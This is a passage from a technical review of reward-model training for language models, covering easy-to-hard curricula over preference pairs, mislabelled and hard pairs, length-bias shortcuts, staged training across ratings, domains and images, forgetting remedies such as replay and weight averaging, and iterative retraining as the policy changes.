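A small margin between two answers' reward scores can mean that the answers are nearly equal in quality or that the label is wrong. In *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 judge 512 of Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness pairs twelve times each, then sorted the pairs by their margin under a reward model trained on the full set. GPT-4 agreed with the original label 83% of the time in the fifth with the largest margins, but less than half the time in the fifth with the smallest. Reward models trained only on small-margin pairs were less than 50% accurate, which means that many of those labels must be wrong or close to random.

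Gao and colleagues, using other data, concluded instead that most hard pairs are not mislabeled. When they reversed the labels of the hardest 40% of pairs, training on those pairs did just as much harm as before. But if half the labels in a group are wrong, reversing all of them leaves half of them wrong, so this test can only rule out a group in which most labels are wrong. A more selective test supports their conclusion better. Reversing only the labels that conflicted with a strong reward model's scores raised a Mistral policy's win rate on AlpacaEval from 12.5% to 13.1%, while training on only the easiest half of the pairs raised it to 28.9%.

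Their explanation is that hard pairs exceed what the model can learn. A 3B model performed best when trained on the easiest 64% of the pairs, and a 14B model when trained on the easiest 81%. This fits their explanation, but it would also fit if larger models cope better with noise.

Pairs can also be hard because their labels, though correct, were made for a different purpose. Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, checked two public data sets that developers often use to teach refusal. In one, the "chosen" answer was only the safer of the two, and 82% of chosen answers were unsafe. In the other, many annotators had judged helpfulness, and 87% of rejected answers were safe. Such pairs are hard for a model of any size that is learning to refuse. An easy-to-hard schedule puts them all at the end, along with the subtle pairs that could refine the model's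 judgement.

### Four stages of constructed pairs

Lin, Li and colleagues construct pairs of roughly known difficulty so that they don't have to score every pair. They released their method, Curriculum-RLAIF, in 2025 and published it in the Findings of ACL 2026. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a language model labels the pairs instead of people.

The base model writes ordinary answers, answers under an instruction to be good (harmless, for example) and answers under an instruction to be bad. The reward model then trains on four equal stages:

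1. Contrastive pairs set a deliberately good answer above a deliberately bad one.
2. The first bridging pairs set an ordinary answer above a deliberately bad one.
3. The second bridging pairs set a deliberately good answer above an ordinary one.
4. Random pairs consist of two ordinary answers, and Llama 3.3 70B decides which is better.

Suppose a user complains that a neighbour plays loud music all night. A contrastive example might pair a sympathetic reply with one that swears. A random example might pair a sympathetic reply with one that suggests asking the neighbour to turn the music down, and these two are much harder to rank.

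Only the last quarter of the pairs needs a judge. The other labels depend on the model having followed its instructions, which smaller models do less reliably. When GPT-4o checked the bridging pairs, it preferred the supposedly worse answer in 11% to 15% of those from Gemma 2B, 4% to 9% of those from Llama 3 8B and 1% to 3% of those from Qwen 2.5 32B. Scores from a separate reward model confirmed that the score gap within pairs shrinks from stage to stage, though the stages overlap a good deal.

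For each of these three base models, the researchers trained reward models on harmlessness, helpfulness and summarisation. They then trained a policy against each reward model with PPO and had GPT-4o compare the policy's answers to 1,000 prompts with the base model's. The table gives the policy's win rate. The last row for each model comes from an ordinary run on the same number of pairs, chosen at random and in no particular order.

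| Base model | Training data and order | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Summarisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | four stages, easy to hard | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| | four stages, shuffled | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| | four stages, hard to easy | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| | random pairs only | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Llama 3 8B | four stages, easy to hard | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| | four stages, shuffled | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
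| | four stages, hard to easy | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| | random pairs only | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | four stages, easy to hard | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| | four stages, shuffled | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| | four stages, hard to easy | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| | random pairs only | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.90 |

For each model, the three four-stage runs use the same data, so they are the best direct evidence that the order of preference pairs matters for a reward model. With Llama on harmlessness, the policy lost to the base model 7% of the time after easy-to-hard training and 14% after shuffled training. The easy-to-hard order led the shuffled one by 6 to 8 points in all nine comparisons. The paper gives no spread for the shuffled and reversed runs, but repeated runs of the full method had standard deviations of only 1 to 3 points, so the lead is unlikely to be due to chance.

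### How much of the gain comes from order

The shuffled run is a weaker control than mixed training would have been. The paper says the stages were shuffled, so the reward model probably still saw one kind of pair at a time and might have finished on the contrastive ones. Mixed training would have spread all four kinds through the whole run. The difference could be large, because with Llama and Qwen the shuffled stages did no better on any task than random pairs alone. A bad sequence of stages may do harm that mixed training would avoid.

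In a comparison closer to mixed training, the same researchers sorted random pairs alone into four stages, from the largest score distance to the smallest. When the distances came from the reward model in training, sorting raised the win rate over unsorted random pairs in all nine cases, but by only 2.9 points on average. When they came from the outside reward model, the average gain was 1.1 points, and four of the nine results got worse. By comparison, the average gap between the easy-to-hard and shuffled stages was 6.9 points. Random pairs cover a narrower range of difficulty than the constructed mixture, which limits how much sorting can help. Still, the benefit of a curriculum over mixed training may be closer to three points than seven.

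The last stage may also matter more than the gradual progression. The easy-to-hard run finishes on random pairs, which resemble what the policy writes at the start of reinforcement learning and are the only pairs a judge has labelled. The hard-to-easy run finishes on answers the model made bad on purpose, which a policy would seldom write. Another schedule in the paper gives some evidence against this explanation. It began with contrastive pairs and raised the share of random pairs from 0% to 100% in steps of 20 points. With Llama it scored 0.86, 0.91 and 0.88, well short of the full curriculum, even though it also finished on random pairs. But it left out the bridging pairs, so the missing data could explain the shortfall. A cleaner test would keep random pairs last and shuffle only the first three stages.

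With Llama, Curriculum-RLAIF's reward models agreed with human labels 77%, 81% and 89% of the time on the three tasks, compared with 71%, 76% and 82% for those trained only on random pairs. The gain was most notable on pairs where annotators had been unsure. However, the reward models differ in their training data as well as its order, and the paper gives no accuracy for the shuffled and reversed versions.

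It is harder to tell whether the curriculum makes the reward model more robust. The paper reports only final win rates for the policy, with no curve of true quality against KL divergence to show when over-optimisation begins. It also doesn't measure calibration or reliance on shortcuts. Win rates would also rise if easy-to-hard training led the policy to write longer answers and GPT-4o rated them higher.

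One result does suggest that the curriculum has a gentler effect on the policy. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the Llama policy scored 68.2% before training, 66.8% after ordinary RLAIF, and 68.3% after Curriculum-RLAIF. The paper attributes this to the curriculum's smooth start, which supposedly protects what the model already knows. But the curriculum was used to train the reward model, which is a separate network from the policy that MMLU tested. The policy may simply have moved less from its starting point.

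### Why easy pairs might teach shortcuts

A pair is easy for a model when the features it already relies on rank the answers correctly, and those features may well be shortcuts. A list of swear words would be enough to rank many contrastive pairs about harmlessness correctly. An instruction to be helpful probably makes answers longer, so many of the pairs about helpfulness could be ranked by length alone. Sorting by the model's own margin has the same weakness, because a model that scores longer answers higher will give wide margins to pairs in which the chosen answer is much longer. Training on easy pairs first could therefore strengthen a reliance on shortcuts that the developer wants to prevent.

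Research on image classifiers and small networks partly supports this worry. *Lazy vs hasty* (2022) studied setups in which the easy examples are those that a shortcut classifies correctly. One was Waterbirds, a data set in which most water birds appear against water and most land birds against land. Ordinary training learned these typical pictures faster than a linearised version of the network did, but relied more on the background. *Complexity Matters* (2024) found that a simpler or more predictive shortcut slows the learning of the real feature, and that the shortcut stays in the network even after the real feature is fully learned. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves that, in a small two-layer network, the shortcut eventually suppresses the real feature.

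The composition of the first stage should then matter a good deal. *Robust Learning with Progressive Data Expansion Against Spurious Correlation* (2023) derives a condition for when a simplified network learns the shortcut first. Let β_c be the strength of the real feature, β_s the strength of the shortcut and α the share of examples in which the shortcut agrees with the label. The network learns the shortcut first when

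β_c³ < β_s³ (2α − 1)

A shortcut that agrees with 90% of the labels meets the condition if it is only 8% stronger than the real feature, while one that agrees with 60% must be 71% stronger. At 50% the right-hand side is zero, so the condition can't hold. The paper's training method therefore starts on a subset in which the shortcut is right exactly half the time and adds the remaining data later, when the network has learned enough of the real feature to tolerate the imbalance.

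A developer could do the same with preference pairs. The first stage would contain pairs that differ clearly in quality, with the chosen answer longer in half of them and shorter in the other half. Lin, Li and colleagues control only the instructions used to generate each answer, so their method doesn't guarantee this balance.

### Whether hard pairs correct the shortcut

People usually reply that the later, harder pairs will undo the damage, and the Bradley-Terry loss gives a good reason to expect this. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of length and correctness, and a long run of easy pairs has brought the weights to 2 and 1. In a typical easy pair, the chosen answer is 2 units longer and 1 unit more correct, so the margin is 5 and further training on the pair changes almost nothing. In a hard pair, the chosen answer is 1 unit shorter and 1 unit more correct, so the margin is −1. Each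 step is scaled by 1 − P, where P is the predicted probability that the chosen answer is preferred, and this factor is about a hundred times larger for the hard pair than for the easy one. With a step size of 1, two steps on such hard pairs bring the weights to 0.88 and 2.12, so correctness counts for more than length.

But the correction depends on the learning rate. If the rate has decayed to a tenth by the time training reaches the hard pairs, the weights after two steps are 1.86 and 1.14, and the model still ranks the hard pair wrongly.

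The effect also depends on which pairs are hard. A hard pair reduces the reward model's weight on length only if the chosen answer is shorter. Two ordinary answers from one model are often about the same length, and a pair of equal length doesn't change the weight. Wrong labels can even increase it if annotators picked the longer answer because they couldn't tell which was right.

An experiment with people supports the reply. *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks* (2026) had participants learn categories that follow a simple rule with some exceptions. At the final test, 22% of those who had gone from simple to complex cases still used only the simple rule, compared with 30% of those who had seen the cases in no particular order and 57% of those who had gone from complex to simple. So starting with the rule did not stop people from learning the exceptions. The complex-to-simple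 group did worst, but it also finished on the simple cases, so here too the last stage may explain much of the difference.

No published experiment has tracked how much a reward model relies on length during easy-to-hard training. The closest evidence comes from WorldPM, whose accuracy grew on pairs where voters preferred the shorter answer, but this improvement happened without a curriculum.

Leaving out the hard pairs altogether carries a clearer risk. Lin, Lu and colleagues trained reward models on the pairs with the largest score distances and varied the share they kept. With Llama 2 7B, the resulting policy beat the data set's chosen answers 90% of the time when they kept 60% of the pairs, and 80% when they kept all of them. As they cut the share from 60% to 40%, results tended to get worse, which they attribute to the reward model learning "a relatively simplified preference".

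Filtering also raised what the paper calls "calibrated accuracy", the accuracy implied by the reward model's margins. This means the margins grew. Since actual accuracy stayed about the same, the model's calibration got worse, despite the measure's name, unless the model had been underconfident before.

### Curricula in direct preference optimisation

Most experiments on the order of preference pairs use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on the pairs without a separate reward model. The policy serves as its own reward model, with the score

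r(x, y) = β log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )

Here π is the probability that the policy gives to answer y for prompt x, and π_ref is the probability under a reference model, usually the policy before training. β is a constant. DPO puts this score into the Bradley-Terry loss, so each training step makes the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one.

In the best-controlled comparison, Kumar and colleagues trained three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters to refuse harmful requests, using three random seeds and the same cleaned pairs for every schedule. With pairs in random order, the models gave harmful answers to 23.5% of the requests in three outside tests. A fixed easy-to-hard order lowered this to 19.3%, and every model improved on every test. Their full method, Staged-Competence, lowered it to 9.9%, so the fixed order alone accounts for less than a third of the gain.

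The larger gains came from methods that changed more than the order. One of them, competence sampling, draws each batch from a pool that starts with the easiest pairs and grows until it contains all of them. Suppose the pool starts near zero and holds a share √t of the pairs once a fraction t of training is over. A pair at difficulty rank d, where 0 is the easiest and 1 the hardest, enters when t = d². Its expected share of the training, relative to an equal share, is

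∫ (1/√t) dt, from t = d² to t = 1, which equals 2(1 − d)

Competence sampling gives the easiest half of the pairs 75% of the training and the hardest tenth 1%. It lowered harmful answers to about 14%, but it nearly filters out the hardest pairs, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of order. Staged-Competence combines this sampling with three stages and makes the current policy the new reference after each stage, which lets the policy move further from where it began.

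Kumar and colleagues' curriculum also produced margins on test pairs about 2.5 times as wide as those of plain DPO, while accuracy rose by only 1 to 3 points. They treat the wider margins as useful confidence, and the policies did resist jailbreaks better. In a separate reward model, the same change would be a warning sign, because such a small gain in accuracy can't justify so much extra confidence.

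Gao and colleagues tested filtering directly by training four models in three ways: on all the pairs in random order, on all the pairs from easy to hard, and on only the easiest 50% to 60% in random order. The sorted run did about as well as the filtered one while both were using easy pairs, then got worse when it reached the hard pairs. The order within the easy pairs made little difference. Changing the learning rate did not prevent the decline. Neither did mixing some random pairs into every batch of the sorted run, which suggests that forgetting was not the cause. These results match the image experiments of Wu and colleagues, where the best schedules for noisy labels worked mostly as filters. They may also help explain why Mordig and colleagues found no consistent benefit from curricula on synthetic puzzles, where hard examples are no more likely to have wrong answers.

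Pang and colleagues found that sorting pairs from easy to hard helped DPO when training used all of them. Their learning rate decayed over the run, so the hard pairs got the smallest steps, which would have limited the harm. They also propose MixDPO, which trains on the easier pairs with DPO and then on the chosen answers of the hardest tenth or so with ordinary supervised fine-tuning. Compared with plain DPO, MixDPO raised a Llama 3 8B policy's win rate on AlpacaEval from 16.8% to 36.7%, or from 9.4% to 14.4% after correction for length, but lowered its Arena-Hard score from 20.4 to 16.6. The method depends heavily on the difficulty ranking. When they swapped the hardest tenth of the pairs with the next hardest tenth, the length-corrected AlpacaEval score dropped to 8.7%, slightly below plain DPO.

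The same experiments include the best evidence that easy pairs teach a preference for longer answers. Pang and colleagues retested Gao and colleagues' method, which trains only on the easy pairs. With Llama 3 8B, its raw win rate was 30.4%, nearly twice that of plain DPO, but its length-corrected win rate was 8.9%, slightly lower than plain DPO's. Almost all of the apparent gain came from longer answers. In Gao and colleagues' own tests, most of the gain remained after the correction, and the corrected win rate with Llama rose from 18.2% to 24.9%. They too list a tendency towards long answers as a limitation, however. The two groups used different judges, which may explain part of the disagreement.

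### How far the DPO results carry over

Gao and colleagues are right to limit their conclusion to DPO, because hard pairs may do less harm to a separate reward model than to a DPO policy. DPO changes the probability of whole answers, and when two answers are nearly identical, training can make both less likely, which shifts probability to answers outside the pair. A reward model can't fail in this way because it only scores answers.

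Supervised fine-tuning on the hard pairs has no exact equivalent for a reward model either, because it doesn't teach the model to score responses. The closest equivalent is the language-modelling loss that Askell and colleagues added during preference pretraining.

The problem of wrong labels does carry over. Lin, Lu and colleagues improved both separate reward models and DPO by removing pairs with small score distances. Their reported gains are somewhat optimistic because they picked the best share of data for each model after seeing the results. Still, no random subset did nearly as well.

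A separate reward model also needs the correctly labelled hard pairs more. It must rank new answers from a policy that keeps improving, and the best few of 64 sampled answers will usually be close in quality. In the Curriculum-RLAIF experiments, reward models trained only on contrastive pairs produced weaker policies than those trained only on random pairs in seven of nine comparisons. Developers should therefore try to remove wrong labels without removing the subtle pairs. Having several judges relabel the pairs with the smallest margins would help, since the judges should agree on a mislabelled pair and disagree on a close one.

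## Training on different data sources and objectives in sequence

An easy-to-hard schedule only reorders the pairs. Developers more often change the source of the labels, the subject matter or the loss between stages, usually because the data they want are scarce and another kind is plentiful. These schedules are harder to judge than curricula because each stage also adds new information.

### Ratings before comparisons

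Annotators can rate each answer separately, for instance from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, or say which of two answers is better. A reward model learns from ratings by regression, which minimises the squared difference between its score and the rating, and from comparisons with the Bradley-Terry loss. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) released the first public data set with both kinds of label for the same prompts and answers, and combined the labels in two stages.

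Their first stage makes two passes over the helpfulness ratings, starting from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. The second makes one pass over 6,766 comparisons. With 128 pairs in a batch, that is only about 53 updates. The annotators had also marked the strength of each preference, s, as 1 (slightly better), 2 (better) or 3 (much better), and the researchers tried three losses on the margin m:

plain: −log σ(m)

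required margin: −log σ(m − s)

weighted: −s log σ(m)

The second loss stays high until the margin is well above s. The third gives a "much better" pair three times the gradient of a "slightly better" one with the same margin. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench.

| Loss on the comparisons | Without the ratings stage | After the ratings stage |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Required margin | 91.5 | 93.0 |
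| Weighted | 92.7 | 93.7 |

The ratings stage adds 1.0 to 1.5 points. But the model trained on ratings alone already scores 93.0, and only second-stage training with the weighted loss improved on that, by 0.7 points. RewardBench has 2,985 questions, so the sampling error at this accuracy is about half a point, and the researchers also used RewardBench scores to choose among saved checkpoints. The benefit of the second stage is therefore uncertain.

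They give two reasons for training on ratings before comparisons. A model that starts with comparisons has a high initial loss, and training on ratings first gives it a better starting point. The two kinds of label also carry somewhat different information. When two answers had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. The second reason supports using both kinds of label, but not using them in this order.

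The main comparison lacks a control trained on both kinds of label throughout. This control would have been unusually easy to run, because both kinds of label belong to the same answers and the two losses could be added together. The extra labels might explain all of the gain. More updates alone probably don't explain it, because a second pass over the comparison data made the model overfit.

The sequence does clearly change the range of the scores. After the ratings stage, they mostly lie between 0 and 4, where 4 means a perfectly helpful answer. The second stage does not keep them on that scale, because the Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the differences between scores. The final model's scores on RewardBench ran from −33.5 to 2.7. A developer can therefore discard every answer below a fixed standard after the first stage but not after the second. The researchers call the ratings model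 "well-calibrated" because of the range of its scores, but they did not test the probabilities those scores imply.

In 2025 Wang, Zeng and colleagues, at the same company, dropped the ratings stage and applied the weighted loss directly to Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. Trained this way on the old HelpSteer2 comparisons, the model scored 77.3% on RM-Bench, against 70.7% for the published two-stage model. The gap was widest on the hard questions, where the wrong answer is longer or more heavily formatted than the right one. On these, the one-stage model scored 64.5% and the two-stage model 48.0%, which is worse than guessing. The newer base model may account for much of the difference, so it can't be attributed to the ratings stage. Still, the two-stage model, which led RewardBench in October 2024, was evidently relying on style, and the gains in the table above did not reveal this.

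### General preferences before specific ones

The second historical case addresses a shortage of data about particular groups of users. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Everyone Deserves a Reward*, wanted reward models for four domains: academic work, business, entertainment, and literature and art. They took 13,000 questions and had ChatGPT answer each one in the role of a researcher, a manager, a talk-show host and a poet. For each domain's reward model, they labelled the answer from the matching role as chosen and the other three as rejected, so the manager's answer is chosen for business and the poet's for literature and art.

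They train a pretrained language model on general preferences, mainly Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness pairs, and then train a separate copy of it on each of four domains. The table gives the average accuracy on those domains for a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model.

| General stage | Accuracy on the domains |
|---|---|
| None | 77.9 |
| Helpfulness and harmlessness pairs | 83.1 |
| The same, plus two more public sets | 82.2 |

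The general stage adds about five points, but adding more general data lowers the result by one point. The result was lower still, at 80.4, when the same procedure started from Alpaca, a LLaMA model that had already undergone supervised fine-tuning on answers from GPT-3. The Tencent researchers suspect that Alpaca had overfitted to those answers. By contrast, Ahrabian and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning helped a great deal with Llama 3.1.

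While the reward models learned their domains, their accuracy on the general pairs fell. Cheng and colleagues show this in learning curves, and they found two ways to limit it. One was the larger general data set, which made the loss smaller in all four domains. The other was to keep predicting text during the domain stage:

loss = Bradley-Terry loss + μ × language-modelling loss on the chosen answer

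The model kept its general preferences with μ = 1 but learned the domain noticeably less well. With μ = 0.1, it kept most of those preferences, and its average accuracy on the domains fell only from 83.1 to 82.9. The extra term therefore works in this later stage as well as in preference pretraining, where Askell and colleagues had found that it improved transfer to later tasks.

This case also had no control trained on the mixed data. The researchers do give a practical reason for training in stages. A company with private preference data may receive a general reward model without the data used to train it. The company then can't mix the two datasets and can only decide how best to do the last stage.

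Training on a single mixture of all four domains would have been pointless, since the answer preferred in one domain is rejected in another. In early tests by Liu and colleagues, reward models trained on pairs with opposite preferences tended to learn shortcuts, such as relying purely on formatting. Writing out the criteria for each pair helped to avoid this. Liu and colleagues give no figures and call these findings under-studied, but the remedy suggests why separate reward models for each domain have become less necessary. A generative reward model takes instructions as input along with the answers, so a developer can at least try to change the criteria by changing the prompt.

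### Staged curation and one mixed run

A reward model can also train on data ordered by quality instead of domain, starting with a broad, noisy collection and finishing on a small, clean one. In Skywork-Reward-V2, which Liu and colleagues describe as a two-stage pipeline, both stages prepare the data. The reward models then make one pass over 26 million pairs with the plain Bradley-Terry loss and a constant learning rate, so they are not an example of training in stages.

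The first stage of curation is a loop that runs eight times. People check a small set of pairs with the help of search engines and language models, and the pipeline then tests a reward model, trained on the data so far, on that set. For each checked pair, the pipeline fetches similar unchecked pairs, and it fetches the most for pairs the reward model ranked wrongly. A wrong ranking brings in eight new pairs, and a correct ranking with probability p brings in 8 × (1 − p), rounded up. For example, a correct ranking brings in four pairs at p = 0.6 and one at p = 0.95. Language models then label the new pairs.

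The second stage labels the remaining tens of millions of pairs without further human work, using two reward models: the best one from the loop and one trained only on human-checked pairs. People who inspected a sample agreed with the models on 86% of the labels the models had kept and 92% of those they had reversed.

An ablation on an early version of the data separates the effect of this work from that of the amount of data. The scores are averages over several benchmarks after the eighth round of the loop.

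| Treatment of the collected pairs | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 72.2 |
| Filtered by language models and a reward model, without human guidance | 74.2 |
| Filtered with human guidance | 79.0 |
| The same, with wrong labels reversed and kept | 83.0 |

The model had scored 70.0 before the loop began. Eight rounds of uncurated data added about two points, and the full curation process added about eleven more. A further 12 million uncurated pairs then brought no improvement. Liu and colleagues also trained separate reward models on nearly every popular public preference set, and one on all of them pooled. The pooled model averaged 68.9 on seven benchmarks, slightly below the 69.4 of the best model trained on a single set. The final 8-billion-parameter model, trained on the curated pairs, averaged 85.8.

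Skywork's new 8B reward model is the best evidence for the view that data quality matters more than the schedule. It is also less affected by style bias, which benchmark averages can hide. It scored 86.5% on the hard questions of RM-Bench, while Skywork's previous 8B model scored 49.3%. Both models use Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and neither was trained with a curriculum. None of the evidence on ratings-first or general-first training shows an improvement close to that size.

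The curation was slow, however. Fewer than 20 annotators took about nine months to produce roughly 100,000 labels, at 2,000 to 3,000 a week and an estimated $0.10 to $0.70 each. The experiments also compare data sets within only one kind of run. They show that uncurated pairs are nearly useless when mixed with better ones, but not that they would be useless in an earlier stage, where later training could correct what the model learned from them. WorldPM's raw votes did help as an earlier stage when the target set was small. A direct test would train first on the 12 million uncurated pairs and then on the 290,000 curated ones that were enough by themselves to beat the best earlier open model.

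Combining data sources can make a reward model less accurate even when each source is carefully labelled. The HelpSteer3 data collected by Wang, Zeng and colleagues have general, science, code and multilingual subsets. A reward model trained on the first three, all in English, scored 79.9% on RM-Bench, and one trained only on the multilingual subset scored 82.4%. A model trained on all four scored 78.5%, lower than either. The two groups of annotators seem to have had different preferences about style. When the right answer was concise, making the wrong answer long instead of concise lowered the English model's accuracy from 84.6% to 59.8%, but the multilingual model's only from 84.7% to 78.3%.

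Nobody has trained on these subsets in sequence. Chen and colleagues' results with conflicting answer formats suggest that the last subset would set the style, so training on the multilingual pairs last might preserve more of the resistance to length bias that those pairs provide. Generative reward models handled the full mixture better. When trained on all four subsets, they scored 82.7% on RM-Bench, close to the English-only version, and outscored both partial versions on JudgeBench.

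### Imitating judgements, then reinforcement learning

Generative reward models are trained in a different kind of sequence, in which the two stages have different objectives. In the first, supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate written judgements of pairs of answers. In the second, reinforcement learning, it writes its own judgements and receives a reward when the verdict matches the human label. DeepSeek-GRM and RM-R1, two families of reward models from 2025, were both trained this way.

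In the version that Wang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *MSRL*, describe, the reward for a judgement has two parts:

reward = 1 if the judgement has the required format + 1 if its verdict matches the label

The model writes eight judgements of each pair, and training favours the above-average ones. If an untrained model produced the required format 2% of the time, only 15% of its groups of eight would contain a well-formed judgement. In the rest, all eight judgements would get the same format reward, so the model would learn nothing about format from them. A short period of imitation comes first to avoid this problem.

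Imitation may also be needed to teach the model to reason. When Wang, Zeng and colleagues used reinforcement learning alone, it worked from a model with earlier reasoning training but not from an ordinary instruction-tuned one. The reward is a weak signal for learning to reason because there are only two possible verdicts, so a judgement with worthless reasoning is still right half the time and then receives the full reward.

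Published scores for these models are little help in judging the value of the sequence. Liu and colleagues list two 32-billion-parameter versions of RM-R1, one built on an instruction-tuned Qwen model and the other on a Qwen model already trained to imitate DeepSeek's reasoning. The second scores higher on RM-Bench (83.9 to 79.1) but lower on RewardBench (90.9 to 92.9). The 27-billion-parameter DeepSeek-GRM scores 88.5 on RewardBench. Skywork's 8B model, a conventional reward model trained in one run, scores 96.4 on RewardBench and 92.8 on RM-Bench. So a more elaborate sequence of objectives has not made up for differences in data, at least on these tests.

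### From text to captions to images

MSRL extends this sequence to reward models that judge answers about images and videos, or the images and videos themselves. Labelled preferences of this kind are scarce, while labelled text preferences are plentiful. Wang, Huo and colleagues reason that most of the skill of judging is the same in both cases, so a model can learn it from text and transfer it. They train InternVL3.5, an open model that reads text and images, as follows:

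1. The model imitates 40,000 written judgements of text answers, then does reinforcement learning on 400,000 text pairs.
2. It does reinforcement learning on about 20,000 multimodal pairs in which a written caption replaces each image or video. A distillation step follows. The model judges each pair several times from the caption, the majority verdict wins, and the most confident well-formed judgement with that verdict becomes a training example. The model then learns to write the caption and the judgement from the image itself.
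3. It does reinforcement learning on about 20,000 pairs with the real images and videos.

Training on captions between the text pairs and the images splits one large change into two smaller ones. The task changes first, while the input is still text, and then the input changes to images while the task stays the same.

The 8B model scored 75.9% on VL-RewardBench, a test of judgements about images, and 80.5% on a second benchmark. A generative reward model trained only on the multimodal pairs scored 66.6% and 76.2% on the same two benchmarks. The researchers also removed one part of the training sequence at a time.

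| Training | VL-RewardBench |
|---|---|
| All stages | 75.9 |
| Without text (stage 1) | 68.8 |
| Without reinforcement learning on captions | 74.3 |
| Without distillation from captions to images | 73.4 |
| Without real images (stage 3) | 72.6 |
| Multimodal pairs only | 66.6 |

Removing the text stage lowers the score the most, by 7.1 points, but it also removes about 440,000 of the roughly 480,000 examples and the whole imitation phase. The final stage adds 3.3 points with only 20,000 pairs. Without the final stage, the model still beats the one trained only on multimodal pairs, which supports the claim that judgement learned from text transfers to images.

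All of these ablations drop a stage, and none reorders or mixes the stages. So the experiment gives good evidence that text preferences are useful to a multimodal reward model, but much weaker evidence that they should come first. A mixed run would use the same number of text, caption and image pairs as the staged run, but draw them in random order after the imitation phase. It might do just as well, or it might do worse because only about one pair in twenty would include images or videos, so the model would seldom train on them and never on them alone.

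### Forgetting between stages

A gradient step on new data changes weights that the model also uses for the old data. If the old data are gone, the loss doesn't measure the damage to the model's performance on them. In the second stage of MSRL, which trains on captions, Wang, Huo and colleagues replayed text pairs to protect what the model had learned from text. They tested different proportions of text pairs on a captioned version of VL-RewardBench.

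| Caption pairs for each text pair | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Captions only | 74.6 |
| 5 | 75.2 |
| 4 | 75.5 |
| 2 | 74.2 |
| 1 | 73.8 |

The best mixture beats captions alone by 0.9 points, which they attribute to less forgetting. With equal parts text and captions, accuracy is lower than with no replay, presumably because the model gets too little practice with captions. All the results fall within two points of each other, and there are no repeated runs to show how much of that difference is noise. The test also covers only the new task, so it does not measure forgetting directly. That would require testing the model on text pairs before and after the caption stage, as Cheng and colleagues did with their general pairs.

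The earlier example with two pairs and two weights makes the remedies easier to compare. Training once on pair A and then once on pair B gave weights of 0.38 on length and 1.12 on correctness, which rank both pairs correctly. A second stage then takes 50 more steps on pair B. The table shows the margins afterwards. A negative margin means the model ranks the pair wrongly.

| Second stage | Margin on A (old) | Margin on B (new) |
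|---|---|---|
| Before it starts | 1.88 | 0.74 |
| Pair B only | −0.06 | 4.62 |
| Five parts B to one part A | 3.24 | 4.19 |
| Pair B only, a tenth of the learning rate | 1.07 | 2.36 |
| Pair B only, length weight frozen | 5.05 | 3.92 |
| Average of the weights before and after training on B | 0.91 | 2.68 |

**Replay** works best of the methods that let every weight change. It uses one sixth of the computing in this example and slows progress on pair B only a little. Its main drawback is that the developer must still have the old data and the right to use them, which rules it out in the private setting that Cheng and colleagues describe. The proportion of old data also needs tuning. Developers who add new preference data in each round of policy training can also use replay, with the pairs from earlier rounds as the old data.

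**A lower learning rate** needs no old data or extra computing, but it slows learning as well as forgetting. In the example, the model gains two units of margin on B for every unit it loses on A at any learning rate, so a lower rate only makes both changes smaller. In HelpSteer2-Preference, the best rate for the comparison stage was 0.000001 after the ratings stage and two or three times higher without it. Because 0.000001 was the lowest rate in the search, an even lower one might have kept more of what the model learned from the ratings.

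**Freezing** part of the network preserves whatever that part has learned, and it saves computation because frozen weights need no updates. MSRL freezes the components that process images while the model trains on text, then unfreezes them for the later stages. Freezing works well in the toy example because the only weight left to train is the one on correctness, which helps with both pairs. If the first stage had left a large weight on length, however, the second stage could outweigh that shortcut but never remove it. In a real network, it is also hard to know which layers hold the shortcut and which hold the useful features.

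Averaging the weights from before and after the second stage requires a stored copy of the earlier model but no further training. It undoes half of the second stage's changes, both helpful and harmful. For a linear model like this one, averaging the weights is the same as averaging the scores. This isn't guaranteed for a deep network, so a developer has to test the averaged model as if it were new.

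The average is one point on a line through the two sets of weights:

w = w₁ + k (w₂ − w₁)

Here w₁ are the weights before the second stage and w₂ the weights after it. Setting k to 0.5 gives their average, and setting it to 1 gives w₂. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues instead extrapolated beyond their second-stage weights, using k = 1.52 in a final step called ExPO. This raised the RewardBench score from 93.7 to 94.1, but they had tried nearly thirty values of k, so part of that gain may come from the search.

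Extrapolation amplifies every change the second stage made, including any forgetting. In the toy example, k = 1.52 would lower the margin on pair A from −0.06 to −1.07. The model that scored 48% on the hard questions of RM-Bench was extrapolated. Testing k = 0.5, 1 and 1.52 on those questions would show whether extrapolation contributed to that score, and would require no new training.

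## Retraining the reward model as the policy changes

The schedules described so far use data that a developer can collect before training starts. Many developers also collect preference pairs while they train the policy, because its answers keep changing. They sample answers from the current policy, have annotators compare them, retrain the reward model, train the policy against it, and repeat. Part of this order is fixed, because the second round's pairs contain answers from a policy trained against the first reward model.

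### Why a reward model goes out of date

In the earlier best-of-N example, one answer in a hundred was bad but got the highest score. Random pairs seldom include such an answer, so the reward model has little chance to learn that it is bad. If annotators instead compare two answers selected by best-of-64 sampling, about half the pairs set a bad answer against a normal one, which is 25 times as often as in random pairs. The search that exploits the error therefore also supplies the examples needed to correct it. Because the reward model ranks these pairs wrongly, they have a large effect on its weights.

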